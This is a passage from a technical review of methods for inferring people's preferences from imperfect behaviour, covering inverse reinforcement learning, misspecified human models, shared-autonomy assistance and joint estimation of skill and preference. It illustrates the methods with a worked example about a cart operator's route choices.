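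### Normative assumptions

When a colleague leaves the office without an umbrella and turns back at the first drops of rain, most of us would agree that she forgot it. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so our agreement can't come from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable, which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

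The noisily rational model makes one such assumption by not allowing β to be negative: people choose higher-valued options more often than lower-valued ones. This rules out the accounts on which Mara is always wrong or wants the slowest trips possible. Bernheim's view that people's direct judgements are never mistaken is another such assumption. If Mara likes trees, it prevents that liking from being treated as a mistake, but it doesn't establish that she likes them.

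To explain her trips, the machine needs a more specific assumption. If its designers assume that operators know how long their daily routes take, it will infer that she prefers the park. If they assume that operators care only about delivery times, it will infer that she is making a mistake. Both assumptions are plausible, and her trips don't favour either one. But the second rules out idiosyncratic preferences before the machine has any driving data, so it will mistake every such preference for an error.

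Asking Mara for her view would help, but her answer may depend on how we ask, as the effect of question order suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to suggest that knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. They use regret to define when a machine overrides someone.

It still makes sense to try to learn preferences despite the theorem, since every inference from data needs some assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would allow a machine to infer the rest. Anyone building such a machine would need to work out how weak the assumptions can be and how much damage they do when they are slightly wrong.

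### Learning a person's biases from data

Instead of being given the planner, a machine could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what a person will do from a map and a reward function. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks but may want different things in each.

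That assumption isn't enough, because a sign-reversed account fits every task at once. They added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, so it can learn the planner from those and apply it to the rest. The second is that the person is close to optimal. In that case, the machine first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

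They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes. Some overvalued immediate rewards, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of the twelve kinds chose noisily. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The version with some known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the version that started from near-optimal planning 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% under the assumption that every demonstrator was noisily rational and 67.0% under the assumption that every demonstrator was perfect.

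Learning the biases therefore helped, but using a neural network to approximate planning lowered the score. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning method scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That may be too pessimistic, because the exact method assumed a perfect demonstrator and its score fell to 8.7% when the demonstrator was simply noisy. Across all twelve kinds of demonstrator it averaged 71.9%, well below both learned versions.

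They also trained the network without the near-optimal start. This version best predicted what people would do in new mazes. For the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum possible reward. This supports Christiano's argument that predictive accuracy doesn't show which part of a person's behaviour to keep.

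No people took part in these tests, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Knowing what a person wants in some tasks is also a demanding requirement. An engineer could tell Mara to make a few deliveries as fast as possible and observe her errors, but would have to assume that she misjudges the square in the same way on an ordinary day.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a more recent and less demanding method for learning from demonstrators who neglect some features. The robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more while directing the person's attention to the features that seemed neglected. The method assumes that the person has one reward function throughout, but uses a separate rationality parameter for each feature in each set of demonstrations. If a person starts to keep the robot's arm away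 from a laptop after being asked to pay attention to the laptop, the method attributes the earlier behaviour to inattention. But the person may have changed their behaviour because the request implied that they should keep the arm away.

A known bias can even reveal what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could try for either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. To learn from this, the machine must already know that the person is over-optimistic.

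### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors are harmless when a machine has unlimited data. Suppose the machine assumes one model of behaviour and the person follows another. The error is harmless if the person always behaves as the assumed model would predict for a reward function equivalent to their own, such as one that ranks all policies in the same order.

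We can apply this test to Mara, who chooses noisily again from here on. If the machine assumes a β of 1 when the true value is 1.1, it infers that the park is 2.2 minutes better when it is 2 minutes better. This error about how noisy she is is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the routes. If the machine assumes that she knows the travel times when she believes the square takes 8 minutes, it infers that the park is 2 minutes better when the square is actually 2 minutes better. This error about her beliefs is harmful because it reverses the order.

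A later and more discouraging analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that a very mild error in the model of human behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they also prove a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to push a joystick. They measure a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match and grows as they differ. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value.

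The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny regions around the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove a positive result for smoother behaviour:

average squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more sharply on the reward. The result requires a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if an action loses favour as some part of the reward grows, it must not regain favour as that part grows further. Even a small maze can violate this seemingly natural condition. In one example, moving up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

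In their simulations, better models of the person did lead to smaller errors in the reward. They also recorded 10 people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the machine's model more like the human players, it estimated the pad's location more accurately. But they combined all 10 players into a single policy, so the experiment doesn't test how well the machine would interpret a player who differed from the others.

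The positive result gives Mara little protection. Hong and colleagues assume that with the correct model of the person, the data would identify a single true reward function, and they set aside cases where it would not. Their bound is also useful only if the error in the model is small. If Mara cares only about time, a model that credits her with accurate beliefs predicts that she will go by the park on 10% of trips, while she actually does so on 90%. The KL divergence is

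0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

This is a large error, but the machine can't detect it, because calculating it requires knowing what she wants. The machine will instead fit a reward function that values the park at 4 minutes. With that reward, its model predicts 90% and appears to have no error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. The designers would get a precise number for how much Mara likes the park even if she doesn't care about it.

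### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't assume any particular model of how people choose. The method starts from a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. It then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

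Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. This requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that the declared limits are close to their actual shortfalls. In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knew about only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a method based on Ziebart and colleagues' approach, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the most frequent behaviour in the demonstrations.

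They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. The learned model ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 63.7% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The older method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

In both tests, the researchers knew that the demonstrators were ignorant because they had made them so. With a real person, the declared limit is a normative assumption expressed as a number. Let v be the extra minutes of travel Mara would accept to go by the park. If v is less than 2, the square is better for her, and by going by the park on 90% of trips she loses an average of 0.9 × (2 − v) minutes per trip. If she cares only about time, v is 0 and she loses 1.8 minutes. A declared limit of 0.5 minutes therefore rules out the possibility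 that she has simply misjudged the square, and forces the machine to conclude that v is at least 1.44. A limit of 2 minutes allows both explanations, so the machine still can't tell which is right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but in Mara's case that check would require already knowing what good performance is.

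The method also assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward function. Shah and colleagues let the rewards differ between tasks and required only the planner to stay the same, but here the assumption fails if two people have different tastes. Suppose Mara does value the park at 4 minutes, and a second operator, Ivo, cares only about time and crosses the square on nine trips out of ten. Each loses just 0.2 minutes per trip by their own standards, so a limit of 0.5 is correct for both. Mara's trips imply that v is between 1.44 and 7, and Ivo's trips imply that v is at most 2.56. The combined range, 1.44 to 2.56, excludes both Mara's true value of 4 and Ivo's true value of 0.

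The designers could not detect the conflict from the result. At v = 2 the two routes are equally good and neither operator loses anything, so the set never becomes empty, however strict the limits are. If the machine then picks a value above 2, it will send Ivo by the park, and if it picks one below 2, it will send Mara across the square.

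## When odd behaviour is explained by false beliefs or limited control

An operator who brakes too early at every stop may believe that her cart takes longer to stop than it does. Several methods for interpreting odd behaviour assume that the person has a sensible aim, and attribute the oddness to false beliefs about the controls or physical limits in using them. Such a method can correct for these problems without changing the person's aim, but it can also mistake a different preference for a false belief or a physical limit.

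### Fitting a person's beliefs about the controls

A system's dynamics are the rules by which actions change the world, such as how sharply a cart slows when its operator brakes. The operator's internal dynamics are what she believes those rules to be. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) describe a way to infer a person's internal dynamics from behaviour. They cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how an object will move. A pilot who makes this mistake will keep thrusting towards a target and then overshoot it, although each thrust would have been right if the craft had as little inertia as the pilot believes.

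Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the dynamics as given and solves for the reward function. Reddy and colleagues instead assign people tasks, so that the machine already has the reward function, and solve for the dynamics that people seem to have in mind.

Their model of choice is the noisily rational one, except that the person weighs the long-run value of an action instead of its immediate reward:

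P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Here s is the current situation, and Q(s, a) is the value the person expects from doing a now and carrying on in the same way. The rationality parameter doesn't appear because the scale of the reward does its job. A second formula, the soft Bellman equation, connects these values to the person's beliefs:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

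The average is over the next situations s′ that the person expects to follow the action, according to their internal dynamics. R is the reward of the assigned task, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. V(s′) is the value of the next situation, which depends on all the actions available to the person there, but mostly on the best ones.

With the rewards fixed, the second equation allows the values to change only if the situations the person expects next also change. If an operator brakes earlier than the task requires, the machine can improve its fit only by changing its estimate of what she believes about the cart. Without this equation, the machine could choose any values that reproduce the person's actions, and it could learn nothing about beliefs from them.

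The computer searches for the internal dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable while the equation holds. In practice, Reddy and colleagues allow small violations and charge for them, minimising

−Σ ln P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ (difference between the two sides of the equation)²

where ρ sets the price of a violation. They assume that beliefs stay the same throughout the recording, so the method suits practised operators who still find the controls awkward better than beginners who learn as they go.

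Several sets of beliefs usually fit the same recordings. If Mara has only ever driven to one stop, the machine could explain everything she does by a belief that any command takes the cart straight there. Reddy and colleagues use two regularisers, or extra constraints, to narrow the choice. One is to record several tasks, because a single set of beliefs then has to account for trips to different places. The other, which they call an action intent prior, assumes that the person expects only outcomes that some real command could produce:

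T_believed(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

T gives the probability of each next situation, and f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who gives command a in situation s expects the effect of command b. Mara may therefore confuse left with right, but she can't expect the cart to fly, because no command has that effect. The designers have to supply this assumption about how wrong people's beliefs can be.

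Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. In a grid of 49 squares, the user had mixed up the four direction buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The method recovered the mix-up more accurately as the number of tasks increased. The action intent prior helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from place to place. In a second test, the user steered a point across a plane, believing that inertia did not exist. The method recovered this belief correctly, and with the method's help the user tended to go directly to the target instead of swinging back and forth around it.

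A third simulation bears most directly on preferences. The machine learned a user's internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then used them to infer what the user wanted in a new task. It recovered accurate rewards, whereas a standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were true did not. A method that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the one that used known rewards. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They add that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

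### Producing the outcome the person expected

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine divide the control of a device, with the machine adjusting the person's inputs. Once the machine has an estimate of the internal dynamics, it can replace the person's command with the one whose real outcome best matches what they expected:

executed action = the a that minimises KL( T_believed(s′ | s, person's command) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

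KL is again the KL divergence, here between expected and real outcomes. The machine doesn't need to be given the person's ultimate goal, because it treats the next situation they expect as the one they intend.

Suppose Mara's cart is rolling towards a stop at 2 metres per second. Full braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second, but she thinks it slows it by only half that. So she starts braking fully 4 metres before the stop, and the cart halts 2 metres short of it. Under the rule, the machine works out that she expects to be moving at 1.5 metres per second after one second of braking. Full braking would slow her to 1 metre per second, so the machine brakes half as hard, and the cart halts where she meant it to.

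Reddy and colleagues tried the rule on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. The best explanation for the players' unassisted flying was that they thought the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces and gentler motion. They seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

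With help, the players landed successfully significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such experiments if the help made no difference. The craft's average speed fell by 30%. Players went from 18 actions per minute to 84, and the quicker switching between thrusters helped them to keep the craft stable. They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

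| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players seem to have distinguished between what they pressed and what they meant, and the help mainly improved how well their intentions were carried out. Even with the help, players on average still disagreed that they had avoided crashing.

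The help each player received was based on a model that the researchers had fitted to the unassisted rounds of all the earlier participants, rather than to that player's own. Afterwards, they fitted a model to each player's own rounds to verify that it matched the one they had used. But the method was choosing among 100 random settings of the game's physics, so a match suggests that the players made broadly the same mistake. It is little evidence of whether the method would detect a player with unusual tastes.

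### How a taste can look like a false belief

The method treats the assigned reward as the player's real one. In Lunar Lander, this reward gives a large bonus for landing between the flags and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. It also penalises speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site.

A pilot might like slow flight more than the task's penalty for speed would justify, and so fire the engine earlier and for longer than the task requires. Because the reward is fixed, the machine has to attribute the extra thrust to noise or a mistaken belief. It could therefore wrongly conclude that the pilot has a false belief about speed, such as thinking the craft falls faster than it does. This is an inference from how the method works, and the study neither tested nor observed it.

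It doesn't cast much doubt on the study's own results. Hardly anyone wants to crash, and the players reported that the help carried out their intentions. They also erred in the opposite direction, by braking too little. But the method would have attributed a similar belief to a player who enjoyed coming in fast and accepted the crashes. That player would have been worse off with a 30% cut in speed.

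Suppose Mara knows exactly how the brakes work and starts braking 4 metres out because she likes to roll slowly past the people waiting at the stop, but the machine attributes this to a false belief that the brakes are weak. She wants to be moving at 1 metre per second after one second, and the machine leaves her at 1.5. If she then brakes even earlier, and the machine keeps updating its estimate, it will count this as further evidence that she thinks the brakes are weak.

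In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one referee asked how anyone would make a person optimise a given reward in a real application. Players mostly accept the score that comes with a game, but Mara would still care about the people standing at the stop even if she were told to reach it as quickly as possible. Another referee thought that people who badly misunderstand the dynamics would usually adapt their rewards to that misunderstanding, and so wanted the method to learn their rewards and their beliefs about the dynamics together.

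The first referee also wondered why anyone in the grid simulation who could see the results of their commands would keep a false belief. Perhaps such a person knows the rules but can't pick the right command fast enough. The same question applies to Lunar Lander, because a player with slow reactions would also do best in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The replacement rule might help in all these cases, but explaining gravity to the player would help only if the player's belief about it is false.

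A machine can also try to correct a person's false belief without changing their commands. Reddy, Levine and Dragan do this in *Assisted Perception* by changing what the person sees. In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) describes a version for Lunar Lander that exaggerates the craft's tilt on the display by an amount fitted to each player, and reports that players kept the craft more level. A player who wants to fly slowly can still do so, because every command goes through unchanged. However, the exaggerated display is false, so the method depends on measuring the player's bias correctly.

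People also have trouble noticing when a machine has misunderstood them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot arm that has inferred, with high confidence, that its user wants a tissue. The most efficient path to the tissue also leads towards a cup, so a user who wants the cup can't tell that the arm is heading for the wrong object. The proposed remedy is for the arm to exaggerate its movement towards the tissue to make its goal clear, so that the user can correct it early.

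Help of this kind can reduce people's sense of agency, their feeling of being the one in control, even when the goal is right. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a joystick to grasp objects with a robot arm and set the amount of assistance with a dial. Their sense of agency fell as the robot's autonomy increased. The Lunar Lander ratings suggest the opposite effect, perhaps because those players had so little effective control to begin with.

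More recent methods for learning from flawed behaviour still depend on known aims. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the explicit model of error and train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The system comes close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. The approach requires that the people it later serves behave like those in the training examples, which will probably include few or no examples of any given idiosyncratic preference.

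*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) traces false beliefs to forgetting. Its simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze, then has to walk to the exit marked with the same object. At every step, the user forgets each memory of the object with probability θ. With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the right exit. At θ = 0.7, the user often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, the user guesses without looking.

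The machine watched the user's movements and estimated θ to within about 0.01 on average after 100 steps. It then chose between doing nothing, giving a reminder for a small penalty, and suggesting a move for a larger one. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less, and it gave reminders to moderately forgetful users. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on suggesting moves because these users would immediately forget a reminder.

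Matching the help to the fault in this way is attractive, and a reminder leaves the choice with the user. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users, and the machine was given the reward and the layout of the maze. A real person might go back for a second look because they like to be certain. A machine that could explain this only as forgetting would infer that they had a poor memory and offer reminders they don't need.

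### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, don't assign the person a task at all. Their program treats the person's preferences, beliefs and biases as unknowns and uses Bayes' rule to estimate them together:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a complete description of a person: what they value, what they believe, how noisily they choose, and whether and how strongly they discount the future. P(θ) is the prior.

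Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, someone values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the values are 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so they prefer to wait for the $110. Once the 30 days have passed, they change their mind and take the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

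Evans and colleagues apply the model to people walking to lunch. One diner sets off towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor route to either place, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start. It makes sense for a naive diner who prefers the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist doughnuts a few steps away. A sophisticated diner with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

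In a third example, the same diner eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once, by the longer route. A model that leaves out changes of mind over time infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people which the diner prefers, 54% (±7 percentage points) said the cafe.

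Both figures are close to even, and the margin includes 50%. The result still shows that a model that includes the right kind of bias can infer a preference other than the most frequent choice. But the diner is fictional, so there is no real preference to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard and list finding a better one as a priority for further work.

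The program can also consider several explanations at once. Suppose the longer route passes a closed noodle shop. The diner may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. When the researchers asked people to explain such walks, their answers covered the same main possibilities as the program's, and both gave more weight to false beliefs and plain preferences than to temptation.

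In Mara's case, this approach would allow for both explanations, that she believes the square is slow or that she likes the park. That is an advantage over a method that rules one out from the start. But her trips fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between them would still depend on the prior.

The model also makes a normative assumption by defining what the diner prefers as the total value of each meal before any discounting for delay. This treats the plan to eat at the cafe as the real preference and the doughnut as a lapse. Bernheim's objection to siding automatically with the plan applies here too. The program could classify a person who enjoys giving in to doughnuts as someone who wants salad and has poor self-control.

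### What the person was able to do

People can fail to do what they intend because of limited control as well as false beliefs. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) consider people who know exactly what they want a robot to do but can't make it do it. In their example, someone uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright, but this person's best effort still spills most of the coffee. The robot has to work out whether the person tilted the cup on purpose.

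The answer depends on what else the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey call the set of demonstrations a person is capable of giving their choice set. The robot can only estimate it, and the estimate enters the noisily rational model through the sum in the denominator:

P(ξ) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β × R(ξ′)), summed over every ξ′ in the estimated choice set

where ξ is a whole demonstration, from picking the cup up to putting it down. A demonstration counts as evidence for a reward function to the extent that it does better, by that reward, than the alternatives in the set.

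We can see the effect by giving the example some numbers. Suppose a person spills 75% of the coffee, and β is 4. Someone who wants the cup upright loses reward in proportion to the fraction spilled, and someone who wants to spill gains it in the same proportion. A third person is pouring some coffee away and wants to keep exactly a quarter, so any departure from 75% counts against the result. The formula gives these probabilities for the demonstration:

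| What the robot thinks the person can do | Wants it upright | Wants to spill | Wants to keep a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Spill 75 or 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Spill 75% only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a clumsy person wants the cup upright but can't spill less than 75% of the coffee. A robot that overestimates this person's ability uses the first row. It reasons that anyone who wanted the coffee in the cup would have spilled less, so it almost rules out the person's real preference. A robot with the correct choice set uses the second row and favours "upright" over "spill" by nearly three to one. A robot that underestimates the person's ability so much that it thinks they had no alternative uses the last row and learns nothing about what they want.

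Jonnavittula and Losey prove the general version for a person who always gives the best demonstration they can. A robot that overestimates the person's ability becomes too confident, and in the worst case certain of the wrong reward function. Underestimating the person's ability makes the robot too uncertain, and in the worst case it keeps its initial beliefs. They conclude that robots should err towards underestimating human ability.

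Waiting for people to reveal their limits doesn't work well, because people try not to give their worst demonstrations when teaching. If a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing even one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. The robot instead generates alternatives that are similar to what the person did or simpler. It adds small random changes to the path, or looks for a similar path that needs fewer or steadier joystick commands. It then assumes that the person could have produced these alternatives and nothing better.

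Ten students tested the method with a seven-jointed robot arm and a joystick that moved in only two directions. They demonstrated each of three tasks three to five times, and the researchers had designed each task to cause errors. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. In another, random noise disturbed the arm while the student tried to stack a marker. In the third, the students had to steer round an obstacle to a waste bin but couldn't rotate the hand.

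A robot that assumed the students could give any demonstration learned to repeat their faults. One that compared their demonstrations only with randomly disturbed versions also failed to learn their objective. The full method came closer to the true reward weights and produced nearly optimal movements. Students also rated it higher on all five survey scales, including whether the robot had learned their objective and whether they trusted it (p < .01).

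The experiment was well designed for detecting when clumsiness is mistaken for preference, but because every task had a correct answer that the students could not reach, it couldn't show how the method treats someone who achieves exactly what they want. The last column of the coffee table suggests what would happen. In the first row, a skilled person who means to keep a quarter of the coffee gets a probability of 0.52, far ahead of the alternatives, because the robot assumes they could have done otherwise. In the second row, "keep a quarter" and "upright" tie at 0.73, so the robot's choice depends on its prior. If the designers never considered that someone might pour coffee away on purpose, the robot settles on "upright" and holds the cup level.

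Underestimating people's ability therefore keeps a robot from copying a clumsy person's spills, but it also makes a capable person's deliberate choices look like the best they could do. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof still holds in this example, since the true reward function remains possible if it was among the original candidates. But the person's behaviour no longer distinguishes it from the others, so a robot that has to act may choose the wrong one.

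*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a related idea to robots that imitate people directly. For every recorded action, the designers define a set of other actions the person might have meant, and the robot may learn one that the person never showed. Earlier methods could only imitate a recorded action or ignore it. The definition of the set acts as an error model, so a wider set lets the robot replace more of the person's deliberate actions along with the slips.

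### When person and robot misjudge each other

A person's behaviour also depends on what they think the robot can do. Mara might avoid the square because she believes the cart can't climb the ramp there. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, study pairs in which each side knows its own abilities and has to find out the other's. They separate ability from the physical world by splitting the effect of an action into two factors:

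P(next situation | action) = Σ P(next situation | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over success and failure. The first factor describes what happens in the world after each, and the second describes how likely this person or robot is to succeed. The robot estimates the human's ability by counting successes and failures, and it also tracks what the human probably believes about their own ability. It earns a small extra reward for bringing that belief closer to the truth.

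Lee and colleagues tested this with a shopping task. The human had a list that the robot couldn't see, and the two took turns picking up items. The human couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. A robot that assumes its partner can pick up anything will see her pass over the cleaning agent every time and may conclude that it isn't on her list. She may also leave the sweets for the robot because she thinks it can pick them up, and a robot unaware of her mistake will conclude that she doesn't want those either.

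The human and the robot could both signal their limits. The human could indicate that she wanted an item but couldn't pick it up, and the robot could hover over the sweets without taking them. The human's signal is especially useful because her purchases alone don't show whether she was unable to pick up an item or didn't want it.

Of the 28 participants, half worked with this robot and half with one that inferred their intentions but had no model of their ability. Over the last three of five rounds, the first group earned significantly higher rewards (p = 0.002). They also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.04), but were not significantly more likely to say it understood their abilities or intentions. The comparison robot lacked both the model of the human's ability and the incentive to teach people about its own ability, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

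Before the analysis, Lee and colleagues removed four participants who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning agent, even though participants could not pick it up at all. The four had probably misread the question or stopped paying attention. But if any of them meant something else, perhaps that the robot was clumsier in general, the researchers would have discarded a sincere answer as a mistake.

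## When odd behaviour is explained by low skill or noise

A machine can also attribute odd behaviour to low skill or partly random choice, without identifying a particular false belief or physical limit. The noisily rational model represents both with a low rationality parameter, β. But a machine can estimate how reliably people pursue their aims only by comparing their choices with the aims it has considered. If a skilled and consistent person has an aim it hasn't considered, it may still assign them a low β.

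### Estimating skill and preferences together

In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimate a person's skill and preferences from the same behaviour. They define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective, so someone with unusual aims can still be an expert. They point out that most earlier methods of rating skill assume there is only one expert way to do a task, and can therefore label people who use other strategies as novices. One such method compares a new user's surgical gestures with a statistical model of an expert's, so a surgeon with an equally good but different technique could score badly.

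They use the same model of behaviour as Reddy and colleagues, but include β explicitly as the measure of skill. The machine assigns a probability to each of many combinations of feature weights and β, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observes more behaviour.

Larger weights with a smaller β would predict the same behaviour, so in the main version of the method the researchers consider only sets of weights that add up to 1. This makes β comparable between people, but the machine still needs data on more than one kind of choice. Suppose it gives weight w to each minute of travel and 1 − w to going by the park. The park then scores higher than the square by (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w, and if Mara goes by the park on nine trips in ten, β × (1 − 3w) must be 2.2. She may care only about the park and be fairly erratic (w = 0, β = 2.2), or care about time as well and be much steadier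 (w = 0.2, β = 5.5). Trips with longer or shorter detours could show which is true, because each length of detour gives a different equation for w and β.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues first tested the method on simulated operators who steered a robot across a grid with one-way preferences on its roads, zones to avoid, slow zones and busy areas. The operators differed in how much weight they gave each feature. The method usually classified an operator's skill correctly as high, medium or low after five trips, but it needed about 15 to estimate preferences well.

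For comparison, the researchers gave one machine the wrong preferences for the operators and had it estimate only their skill. It often overestimated or underestimated their skill, and in a further test with unskilled operators, its estimates didn't improve when the number of trips doubled from 20 to 40. The researchers gave another machine the wrong skill level and had it estimate only preferences. Its regret was about 100 times that of the machine that estimated both.

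The researchers chose the wrong values deliberately, so these results show the damage a bad assumption can do, which may not be typical. The machine that estimated both preferences and skill also had an advantage, because its list of candidates always included the operator's true values. When the researchers left them off the list, the average error in estimated skill tripled and regret grew about sixfold. Designers are likely to leave off idiosyncratic preferences. A second version of the method searches a continuous range of weights instead of a list, and in a further comparison this cut regret by roughly half or more. But it still can't give weight to a feature that it doesn't measure.

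The researchers also applied the method to recordings of six people from an earlier study. They had drawn roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot through it once. The results for four of them show how closely the estimates of skill and preference depend on each other. The β values here are converted from the paper's inverse scale.

| Person | Steps taken | Times against a road's direction | Share of steps on roads | Inferred weight on roads | Inferred β |
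|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 02 | 130 | 15 | 85% | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| User 06 | 162 | 23 | 43% | 0 | 3.3 |
| User 07 | 132 | 15 | 74% | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| User 08 | 176 | 40 | 74% | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Users 02 and 07 drove almost equally far, went against the roads' directions equally often and never entered a restricted area. Yet the machine rated user 07 about a third as skilled as user 02. User 07's single trip was consistent with being skilled and indifferent to the roads, or unskilled and indifferent to the restricted areas. The machine averaged over both explanations, so its estimate of skill was low.

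With user 06, the machine may have made the opposite mistake and treated poor steering as a preference. This person had drawn the roads but stayed on them for less than half of the trip, and the machine inferred that they steered well and didn't care about roads. A robot that followed the inferred preferences perfectly would have finished in 112 steps, but it would have broken the person's own rules about direction 37 times, whereas the person broke them 23 times.

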